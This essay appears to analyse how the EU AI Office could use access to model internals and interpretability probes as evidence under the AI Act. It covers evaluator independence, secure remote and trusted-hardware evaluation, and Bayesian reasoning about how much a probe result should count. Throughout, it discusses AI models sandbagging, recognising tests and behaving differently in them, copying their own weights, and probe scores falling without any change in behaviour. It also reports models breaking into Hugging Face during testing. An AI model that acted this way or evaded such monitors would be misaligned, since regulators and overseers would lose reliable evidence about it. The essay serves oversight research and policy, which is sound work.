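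If the evaluation leads to preliminary findings against the provider, the provider can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. Outside lawyers and technical experts that the provider has named in advance can normally see the documents on the file in full, though not the Commission's internal papers. If the Commission ever builds its own probe, a provider facing a fine because of a trait score should be able to have a competent expert recalculate it, and these rules mostly allow that.

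### What changed after the March draft

The draft regulation that the Commission published in March 2026 already contained the main access powers, including those over weights, hosting infrastructure and logging, and the final text keeps them all. Uuk supported these powers and made seven recommendations for the rest of the draft. The final text partly follows the recommendations on experts. It adds a requirement that experts declare conflicts of interest. It also adds a power for the Commission to end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, though Uuk had wanted the Commission to be obliged to do so.

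Several of the other criticisms still apply to the final text:

- The 12-month period is short by European standards. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years.
- Nothing stops an expert from taking a job with a provider straight after evaluating its model. Uuk proposed a 12-month ban.
- The regulation doesn't set a minimum length for evaluations.
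- It doesn't expressly cover versions of a model without safety mitigations. The reference to employees' access probably does, at least where staff use such versions.
- The Commission doesn't have to publish even a summary of what it finds.

The lack of publication is a particular problem for interpretability. If the Commission found that a widely used kind of probe failed on a frontier model, other providers might keep relying on it because they wouldn't know. A redacted summary could warn them without revealing the model's weights.

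### Whether anyone has used the power

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests that the AI Office sent in August 2026 included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. But the power to request information is different from the power to demand access to a model.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Claude Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. This doesn't look like a use of Article 92 either, because ENISA is separate from the AI Office and Brussels had been negotiating for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

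By early December there seemed to be no public report of a decision ordering a provider to give access to its model. That is weak evidence about what the AI Office intends, because the regulation was less than four months old, the Office normally has to ask for information before it evaluates a model for compliance, and it doesn't have to announce an access decision.

### What outside evaluators get in practice

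External evaluators of closed models have mostly had black-box access, sending prompts and reading the outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning. They have also had little time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside teams got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, for example, METR wrote that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, without access to the model's internal reasoning. That may be slightly too strong, since fine-tuning can sometimes expose sandbagging, but fine-tuning also requires more access than an ordinary API provides.

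Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The first is black-box access with basic information about the model. The second adds fine-tuning, control over token sampling, and the probabilities of output tokens. Only the third includes full access to activations and gradients. They match these levels to the Code's language and conclude that the second is the state of the art and the third goes beyond it. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluators had piloted such white-box access on a closed model.

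A provider could cite that conclusion to refuse an outside evaluator's request for activations. The argument would be weak if the provider itself relied on a probe, because the Code lists activations among the things evaluators may need, and nobody can repeat the measurement without them. Charnock and colleagues also based their levels on public information and expected them to change.

Conditions for outside evaluators may already be changing. In September 2026 several AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

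Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with agreed limits on their access, to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused a request for activations, readers could in principle learn that from Apollo's report, which would be an improvement on most earlier evaluations.

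However, working at the company's invitation puts pressure on evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's standard for independence overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't remove an evaluator's fear that the company won't invite it back after a critical report. An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 has less reason for that fear, because the provider doesn't decide whether the expert is appointed again.

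### Trade secrets and the security of weights

Companies have good reasons to be careful with a model's internals. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model, usually with safeguards they can remove. Smaller leaks are also risky. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients make reverse engineering even easier.

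The usual reply is that an evaluator can run experiments on a model's weights without having a copy of them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator sends code to the company's servers, where it reads or changes activations, and only the results come back. Research tools for this already exist, such as NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric. A probe suits this arrangement well because the evaluator may need only one number per transcript, and it is difficult to steal a model from so little output.

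Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises, where the company can control what leaves the building. But they think this is unrealistic as a general rule, because governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or as a threat to their sovereignty, so they examined ways to protect remote evaluations. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an API key online to a state intelligence service attacking the evaluator's systems.

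Some of their safeguards conflict with the Commission's rules. They recommend tamper-proof logs of who accessed what and which computations each person ran, but the Commission can order a provider to switch off its logging. As a compromise, the Commission or a trusted third party could hold an encrypted log and open it only after a suspected theft or a dispute over the result. The regulation doesn't explicitly provide for this, but the Commission could probably include it in the conditions of an access decision.

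### Hardware that confirms what it ran

An evaluator with remote access sends a transcript to the company's server and gets back a score of 1.2, but can't see whether the server ran the right model, or any model at all. Trusted execution environments might help. These are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or tamper with. Through remote attestation, the processor can also produce a signed statement of what it has loaded.

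A check of a trait score might go like this:

1. The provider gives the AI Office hashes of the model's weights, the probe and the scoring code, before it knows which transcripts the Office will use.
2. The protected area loads all three, and the processor calculates their hashes and signs them with a key built in by its manufacturer.
3. The Office verifies the signature, compares the hashes and sends its transcripts in encrypted form.
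4. The model processes them inside the protected area, which returns only the scores.

The provider's weights and the Office's transcripts both stay private. If the provider had swapped in a better-behaved model, the hashes wouldn't match.

Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted hardware the most promising way to keep a model private during an evaluation, but in March 2025 they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Nvidia's H100 chip and its successors have a trusted hardware mode, but a frontier model runs on many chips, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

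Cryptography could reduce that dependence on hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could use one to prove that a model with a given hash scored below 4 on a given transcript. The probe's arithmetic would be easy to prove, but the proof would also have to cover every layer of the model up to the one the probe reads. Tlaie and Farrell doubted that such proofs would scale to the largest models soon. They were more pessimistic about homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

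All these techniques establish that a particular calculation took place. The Office would still have to confirm that customers use the model with that hash, perhaps by requiring attestation from some of the servers that handle real traffic. Attestation also doesn't show that the probe was trained well enough for its score to be reliable.

### Checks that need less access

Some simpler checks require no special hardware. The AI Office could send a provider 200 transcripts whose labels only the Office knows, ask for the probe's scores and calculate the error rate itself. But a dishonest provider could have people or another language model label the transcripts, then invent scores to match. The Office could make this harder by using transcripts whose text doesn't reveal the label, such as identical refusals from models with and without a hidden goal. However, it would need versions of the provider's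 own model to produce them, so it would still have to ask for access.

Researchers can also publish the method and test it on models with public weights. These tests show whether the method works in general, but they can't confirm a measurement from a closed model.

A company can also vouch for its results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is more credible when a provider makes it in response to a formal request from the AI Office, because the provider can be fined for a misleading answer, but it would still not reveal an honest mistake.

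### A favourable result picked from many

Suppose a provider tries five layers, two pooling rules and two prompt wordings, which makes 20 probes. If each probe has a 5 percent chance of giving a bad model a clean result, and the probes make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one gives a clean result is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A provider that reported only the cleanest result would have a 64 percent chance of clearing the bad model. Probes trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 percent. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who gets an alarming score may look for a bug, find one and stop looking once the score seems reasonable.

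Behavioural tests have the same weakness, but an outsider with an API key can check whether the result holds by trying other prompts. Checking a probe's result on another layer requires access to the model's activations.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone doesn't reveal such decisions. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For a probe, the provider could register the layer, pooling rule, prompts and threshold with the AI Office before scoring the final model, then report any departure from the plan.

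An evaluator can also check a measurement more easily if the provider states precisely what the score is supposed to show. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A claim that "the model shows low deceptiveness" is hard to test, but an evaluator could test the claim that a named probe, at a threshold the provider set in advance, flags fewer than 1 percent of replies to a given set of prompts.

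Once evaluators can read activations, they could also run all 20 probes and report the full range of results. If 19 give a clean result, the choice of probe hardly matters, but if only 6 do, the provider would need to justify its choice. This is probably the best remedy for selective reporting, because it doesn't rely on the provider's records and the extra probes take little compute once the model has processed the transcripts.

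### Scores that don't carry over between models

The scale of activations differs between models, so the AI Office can't set one threshold for all companies. It also can't assume that a threshold set for one model will suit the same company's next model.

Part of this is easy to fix. The provider can express a score relative to the model's ordinary conversations:

standardised score = (score − ordinary mean) / ordinary standard deviation

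If a model scores 4.33 and its ordinary conversations have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1, its standardised score is 2, meaning two standard deviations above the mean. Another model that scores 4,300, with a mean of 3,300 and a standard deviation of 500, also has a standardised score of 2. This doesn't make the two models equally deceptive, because the probes may detect different things, and one model's ordinary conversations may be more deceptive than the other's.

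Error rates on the same set of planted flaws would be easier to compare, but they mainly measure the quality of the probes, not differences between the models. The AI Office usually needs to know whether a particular model's risks are acceptable, not how it ranks against others. Comparisons with earlier versions of the same model may be more useful for judging those risks.

### Too few people who can do it

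Orgad and colleagues observe that using interpretability methods requires a deep understanding of model internals and specialised software, expertise that people outside the field often lack. This is less of an obstacle for simple probes than for other methods. A competent machine-learning engineer can rerun a logistic probe in a day or so, given the right files. It takes much more experience to notice that the training examples contain a confound, or that the probe reads an unsuitable layer.

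Because many people with that experience have ties to AI companies, the rules on independence could exclude some of the best candidates. An evaluator who had just spent four months inside OpenAI would have a recent contract with a provider. The Commission would have to consider this even if the evaluation concerned a different company, but it could still appoint the evaluator.

Uuk suggested a transition period until August 2028, during which people could move from AI companies into evaluation without restrictions based on their past ties. Stricter rules would follow. The proposal would allow some conflicts of interest in order to get competent evaluators, which seems sensible for a field this small, as long as experts have no current ties and declare their past ones. The final regulation has no such transition period and includes the 12-month criterion from the start, though the Commission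 decides how much weight to give it.

### When providers train towards the score

Once a score counts as evidence, a provider has a reason to improve the score, and the easiest way to do that may not improve the model. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A model's activations can change so that a probe stops responding to a trait the model still has. Anyone who repeated the measurement exactly would get the same false negative, so replication would not reveal the problem.

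Companies can also train a model to do well on a behavioural test. But a model that has learned to stop lying in a test has at least changed its behaviour in that test, whereas a probe score can fall without any change in behaviour.

The most useful safeguard is a held-out probe that the provider has never seen. The AI Office or an outside evaluator would train it on different examples and read other layers, then compare its results with the provider's. If the provider's probe flags 1 percent of replies and the held-out probe flags 15 percent, the gap needs an explanation. The cause might be innocent, such as a poor held-out probe, so the evaluator should first test that probe on copies of the model with known flaws.

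Held-out probes have to stay secret, so the power to disable logging is valuable. If the Commission relied on a probe in its preliminary findings, the provider would be entitled to the documents that those findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. The Commission might then have to train a new probe before the next evaluation, so it would be wise to keep several.

Providers should also disclose how they have used a probe. The AI Office could ask whether the probe's scores influenced training, the choice of training data or the choice between candidate versions of the model. Such use need not be banned, since a company may have good reasons for it, such as finding faulty training data. But the company should then offer a different measurement as evidence that the model is safe.

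Earlier versions of the model can help test the answer. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints, and an evaluator with such access could run the same probe and behavioural tests on several of them. Suppose the probe's deception score falls from 5 to 2 during training. If the share of false statements in well-disguised tests also falls, from 12 percent to 3 percent, the model has probably become more honest, but if it stays at 12 percent, the probe has probably stopped working. The comparison is less informative when a model recognises the tests, because it may then make fewer false statements without having become more honest.

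## Which obligations could internal measurements help to meet, and in what role?

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what a provider wants the measurement to prove. A probe that is too unreliable to establish that a model is honest may still be good enough to show that a test went wrong. A provider could use an internal measurement in four roles:

- as sole evidence, where a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" rests on the measurement alone;
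- as corroboration, where behavioural tests already support the claim and the measurement agrees with them;
- as a check on behavioural tests, where the measurement indicates whether the model recognised a test or deliberately did badly on it;
- as part of a safeguard, where a probe runs while people use the model and blocks requests or alerts staff.

A result does not become corroboration just because a company labels it that way. Orgad and colleagues count interpretability work as actionable if it informs decisions that people would not have taken otherwise. If a company would have released its model whatever the probe found, the probe result contributed very little, however much space it takes up in the Model Report.

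### The four duties

The table sets each role against each duty in Article 55(1).

| Duty | Sole evidence | Corroboration | Check on behavioural tests | Part of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | No. Adversarial testing is compulsory. | Yes, for kinds of deception on which the provider has validated the probe. | Yes, the best fit. A failed test means little if the model held back. | Only when the safeguard is itself under test. |
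| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No. A bad trait is dangerous only in a model that can act on it. | Yes for loss of control, less for the other risks. | Yes. A provider with reason to doubt its tests should leave a wider safety margin. | Yes. Probes already screen prompts for misuse. |
| Track and report serious incidents | No. Logs and the damage itself show what happened. | Yes, when investigators look for the cause. | Slight. It could explain why earlier tests missed the problem. | Yes. An alert could reveal an incident or a near miss sooner. |
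| Keep the model and its infrastructure secure | No. The duty mostly concerns accounts, networks and buildings. | Slight. | Slight. It could show whether a model held back in a test of its ability to escape. | Some. A probe could flag a model that is trying to copy its own weights. |

A provider cannot meet any obligation with an internal measurement alone, but could use one to support a single step in a longer argument, for instance that the model did not detect that a particular test was a test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output, so there may be no behavioural evidence on this point.

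Interpretability measurements are easiest to defend as safeguards, because outsiders can check a safeguard without looking inside the model. If a provider claims that its probe-based filter stops 95 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, a red team can send 1,000 such requests and count how many get through, without settling whether the probe detects malice or just vocabulary. The Code, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a mitigation. A probe reads activations, which are neither inputs nor outputs, but the list of examples ends with "other emerging safety mitigations", so a probe would fit. Outsiders can't check a monitor meant to catch the model's own scheming in the same way, because nobody has 1,000 genuine examples to test it with.

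Internal measurements are most useful in the later stages of incident reporting, because investigating a model's activations can take weeks. A signatory normally has five days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can leave the root cause analysis for the updates, due at least every four weeks, or for the final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

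The security duty is relevant to a model's traits because the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company, and the Code names sandboxing as the measure. A probe could serve as an extra alarm. A company that used a probe instead of a sandbox would have to show that it achieved the same objective, which seems unlikely to succeed.

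### The four specified risks

A trait score describes what a model tends to do, so it is most relevant to risks that arise from those tendencies. The clearest example is loss of control, because researchers have built trait scores for several of the sources of this risk that the Code names, such as deception and power-seeking.

The Code's appendix lists a model's ability to know if it is being evaluated, and its ability to evade human oversight, as capabilities. Signatories must define risk tiers by capabilities. Deceptiveness is a propensity, but a signatory could define a tier partly by how reliably its model recognises tests, and use the model's activations to measure that.

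Trait scores cover about half of the problem of harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers. A score for deceptiveness or sycophancy is relevant if a model manipulates people unprompted. If a person uses the model to run a propaganda campaign, the model's inclinations matter less than how persuasive it is and whether it refuses. Testers measure persuasiveness by having people read the model's messages. A deception probe would also miss manipulation that relies on true statements, as much propaganda does.

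Trait scores reveal little about whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a network. An honest, obliging model with expert knowledge of chemistry would score very well, and the accuracy of its instructions would make them more dangerous. To measure such capabilities, companies have to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it good tools and repeated attempts.

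Tlaie and Farrell are more optimistic about detecting capabilities from a model's internals. They argue that an evaluator who can inspect a model's activations could reveal latent harmful capabilities whatever setting the model is used in. This may be true of knowledge, since a probe might detect that a model distinguishes a working recipe from a faulty one even though it refuses to discuss either. But an attack takes many steps, and evidence that a model knows the facts doesn't show that it can carry out those steps in order, recover from mistakes and finish.

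For weapons and cyber risks, internal measurements can still help to check whether a model that fails a test is sandbagging, and to filter out misuse. Cyber offence risk also depends partly on the model's inclinations. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, nobody had asked them to attack that company. Such an incident belongs as much under loss of control as under cyber offence, and a signatory would do well to assess it under both.

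### What a result does to the odds

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has some harmful propensity, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. A probe flags 90 percent of models that have it (the true-positive rate, t) and 5 percent of models that don't (the false-positive rate, f). With p as the prior probability, Bayes' rule gives:

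chance after an alarm = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

chance after a clean result = (1 − t)·p / ((1 − t)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 models, 100 have the propensity. The probe flags 90 of those 100 and 95 of the other 1,900. So 90 of the 185 flagged models have the propensity, or 49 percent, compared with 10 of the 1,815 unflagged models, or 0.6 percent.

A true-positive rate of 90 percent is too high an estimate for a propensity that arose naturally, because published figures often come from easy conditions. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about history that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to tell the prompts apart rather than to detect lying.

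Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on lies that researchers had trained into models, and the better probe's results suggest a lower, more realistic detection rate. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65, so with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, its detection rate would be 2 × 0.65 − 0.95 = 0.35, or 35 percent. These figures are for single replies, so they are only a rough guide to whole models.

| Share of harmful models the probe catches | Chance of the propensity after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
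|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 35% | 27% | 3.5% |

The regulator started with a 5 percent probability that the model has the propensity. An alarm from the weaker probe still raises that probability about fivefold, while a clean result barely lowers it. To get below 1 percent after a clean result, a provider would need a probe that catches at least 82 percent of harmful models.

A provider may be able to raise the catch rate by using probes that target specific types of deception. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to match their probes to the threats they worry about, and found on synthetic data that targeted probes often beat the general probe when the type of deception was known in advance. Signatories already have to write scenarios for each systemic risk, so they could name the type of deception in each scenario and choose a probe for it. This would not improve detection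 of types of deception that the scenarios leave out.

Suppose a behavioural audit catches 60 percent of harmful models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. A clean audit reduces the chance that a model is harmful from 5 to 2.2 percent. If the weaker probe also gives a clean result, and its misses are unrelated to the audit's, the chance falls to 1.5 percent. If the probe misses every harmful model that the audit misses, its clean result adds no reassurance and the chance stays above 2 percent. A regulator should therefore ask how often the two miss the same planted flaws before giving any credit for their agreement.

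The same weak probe technology could be more useful as a check on the audit. Suppose internal measurements show that the model recognised most of the audit's scenarios as tests, and suppose an audit under those conditions would catch only 10 percent of harmful models. The clean audit then leaves the chance that the model is harmful at 4.7 percent instead of 2.2, so the audit was hardly worth running. The internal measurement would have changed the regulator's view considerably without detecting sabotage, though its accuracy about test recognition would also need validation.

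### What a signatory would write in its Model Report

A signatory could use results from internal measurements in several parts of the Model Report, most naturally in the explanation of its safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires this margin to allow for the limits of the assessment, including evaluations that failed to bring out everything a model can do. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at 50 percent success on a set of hacking tasks, and its model scores 38 percent. If the company's checks for sandbagging can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed by 10 points, it should treat the score as 48 percent, which reduces the margin from 12 points to 2.

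For loss of control, an entry might report an experiment like the following (the figures are invented). In 1,000 audit conversations, the model did something harmful in 20. A probe indicated that the model had recognised 400 of the conversations as tests, including 8 of the harmful ones. When the company reran those 400 while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, 40 were harmful instead of 8. This raised the total from 20 to 52, so the company reports 5.2 percent beside the original 2 percent and bases its risk estimate on the higher figure. It should add that the suppression may have disabled a safeguard, a possibility that Anthropic raised about its own model.

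Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to state foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold. One of these conditions could be based on a trait score. For example, a company might write that it will reconsider the case if the share of replies its probe flags in ordinary use doubles. If the share later doubles, the company has a reason to update the Model Report, so it has attached an obligation to the readings of a research tool. I expect many lawyers would advise against including such a condition, though it would also be among the more convincing things a company could put in the report.

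Signatories must also describe the limits of their mitigations. The Code's example is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later ones harder to identify. This applies to a company that has trained its model against a probe, and the company should say so wherever it cites the probe.

### What a provider outside the Code would have to prove

Recital 117 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets providers use alternative adequate means even when a code exists, so declining to sign is not in itself a breach. But if a provider outside the Code rests part of its case on a probe, and the AI Office rejects the probe, that part of the case fails. Such a provider would still have to carry out adversarial testing and test capabilities separately. For the probe itself, it would need to show at least:

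- that it fixed the protocol before measuring the model, and that others could follow it;
- that the probe finds planted flaws in versions of this same model, at a stated rate of false alarms;
- that the planted flaws resemble the propensity in question;
- that simpler tests would not have done as well.

The hardest thing to demonstrate is that planted flaws resemble natural ones, because researchers have few natural examples. The provider would also have to propose its own standard of accuracy for trait scores, because the Commission has not set one. For training compute, the Commission requires estimates to be within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

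A company that publishes its model's weights would be in a better position, because independent researchers could rerun the probe and the AI Office wouldn't have to take the company's word for the result. For a closed model, a case built mainly on internal evidence looks weaker than one built on following the Code's methods without signing the Code.

### Could the AI Office demand internal evidence?

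The AI Office can already ask a provider for any results it has from internal measurements, and can request the access needed to make its own. It is less clear whether the Office could order a provider to build and run a probe. No provision mentions this, so the Office would have to argue that an evaluation without internal measurements falls short of the state of the art. The Act can be read to support that argument or the opposite one. Christoph Winter, who edits a Cambridge legal commentary, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the main provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

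The EU law principle of proportionality also limits what the Office can demand, because it requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The European Commission gives this principle as one reason why each decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means and conditions. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what the principle could mean for model evaluations. Nine of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

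An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest that it should be realistic, sensitive to changes in the model, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. A general deception probe is reasonably specific to loss of control, but on present evidence it would probably not count as rigorous. A check for evaluation awareness has a narrower purpose and is more likely to count as rigorous, as long as it uses many prompt wordings.

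An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes cost and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive model components, an example Mougan and colleagues give. The Office therefore could not justify demanding a probe where asking the model whether it had answered truthfully works equally well, as it did for the models with hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. It would have a much better case for demanding a probe for agents, since the same team's best probe detected far more sabotage than a language model reading the transcripts did. For suspected sandbagging, the Office should probably ask for fine-tuning first, unless nobody has a correct solution for the model to learn from.

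The burden also depends on who does the work. A company that already runs a probe on every checkpoint could run it on 500 more transcripts in an afternoon. Giving an outside team access to the weights is far more intrusive, and the Office should be able to explain why asking the company to run the measurement itself was not enough.

Balancing means asking whether the burden clearly outweighs the information gained, given the model's risk and the provider's size. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, if a company chooses to train a model in a way that makes its written reasoning unreadable, it removes an easily obtained source of evidence. It would then have less reason to object if the Office asked for measurements from the activations.

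Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and using more expensive or intrusive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. They illustrate this with three tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, points the model to the relevant code. If the model fails even with that help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If it succeeds, the regulator could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

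This works less well for propensities. A deceptive model would also pass an easy honesty test, so passing one is not informative in the way that failing an easy hacking test is. Even for hacking, the inference holds only if the model tried. This is a reason to include an internal check for sandbagging or test recognition that takes few resources at the first stage, if it works well enough to be suitable at all.

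Regulators have some discretion when proportionality depends on a complex technical assessment, and Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle favours continuing to evaluate until the risk estimate is reliable enough. So the AI Office could probably demand a new internal measurement from a provider if it had specific reasons to distrust that provider's behavioural results. A general order requiring every provider to submit a deception score would be much harder to defend, and at present it should not be upheld.

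### Positions on regulatory use

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. It argues that auditors who can see weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. It also calls for access to training methods, data and internal test results. Much of this access would produce better behavioural evidence, since even a stronger attack produces a transcript of the model's outputs. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument for access and still doubt trait scores.

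Tlaie and Farrell complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe", and compare it to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison makes current probes sound a little better than they are, because biologists can usually agree on what they are looking at, and researchers agree less about what probes show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a scale of assurance levels and calls for auditors to have "deep, secure, and timely access".

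Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give an economic reason for independent access. They model an AI provider whose customer would find it costly to switch. The provider chooses how open it is to inspection and how much effort to spend on reducing harm. In their invented example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the provider does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the provider does only the minimum that buyers can see, which reduces the chance to 37 percent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 percent, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. The model suggests that a trait score only the provider can compute could improve its paperwork without making harm less likely, because the provider controls the evidence. The argument supports access for outsiders more than any particular measurement.

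Others think the methods are too immature for regulators to rely on. For this reason, Dario Amodei advised in 2025 against mandating interpretability, although his company uses it more than most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda were sceptical because researchers lacked confirmed examples of strategic deception on which to test a detector. Probes have improved since, but such examples are still scarce.

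*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor needs. One of its reasons is that black-box tests work on models of any architecture, which is an advantage over probes. Another is that black-box test results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds for models that often recognise tests and act differently in them.

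*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a method that uses no internal measurements. An authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, as aviation regulators do for aircraft functions. A statistical tool would then make many slightly altered copies of an input, record the network's confidence in a wrong answer for each copy, and estimate how often a random alteration would cause an error. On small collision-avoidance networks, the tool's estimates came within 1 percent of the exact value.

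Levy and Perl's method would suit a braking system, their case study, better than a general-purpose model. They acknowledge that it covers random faults, not deliberate attacks, and that its statistical assumptions don't always hold. It would also miss a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, since that behaviour isn't a random fault and sampling more test inputs would not expose it. But a regulator could still adopt their idea of setting the acceptable failure rate before any measurement, for both trait scores and behavioural tests.

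The remaining position is that internal evidence should supplement behavioural tests. The Code comes close to this by providing for access to activations where appropriate. Cooney and colleagues' weaker hope, that lie detectors could be one audit tool among several, amounts to the same position. But people who turn the Act into working evaluations have mostly left activations out. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models on the Code's four risks by running existing benchmarks in their original form, with altered wording, and in more realistic agent tasks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses generated text, records of agents' actions and, where available, the probabilities that a model assigns to its words.

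One rule in the framework by Raza and colleagues would suit internal evidence well. Certain bad results override the normal scoring, so an agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20 percent or more gets the lowest safety rating however well it did elsewhere. A regulator could treat a validated probe similarly. If the probe raised an alarm, the provider could not call the risk acceptable until someone had investigated, while a clean result would earn little credit. A company could avoid the alarm by never running the probe, so the AI Office would need to be able to request one.
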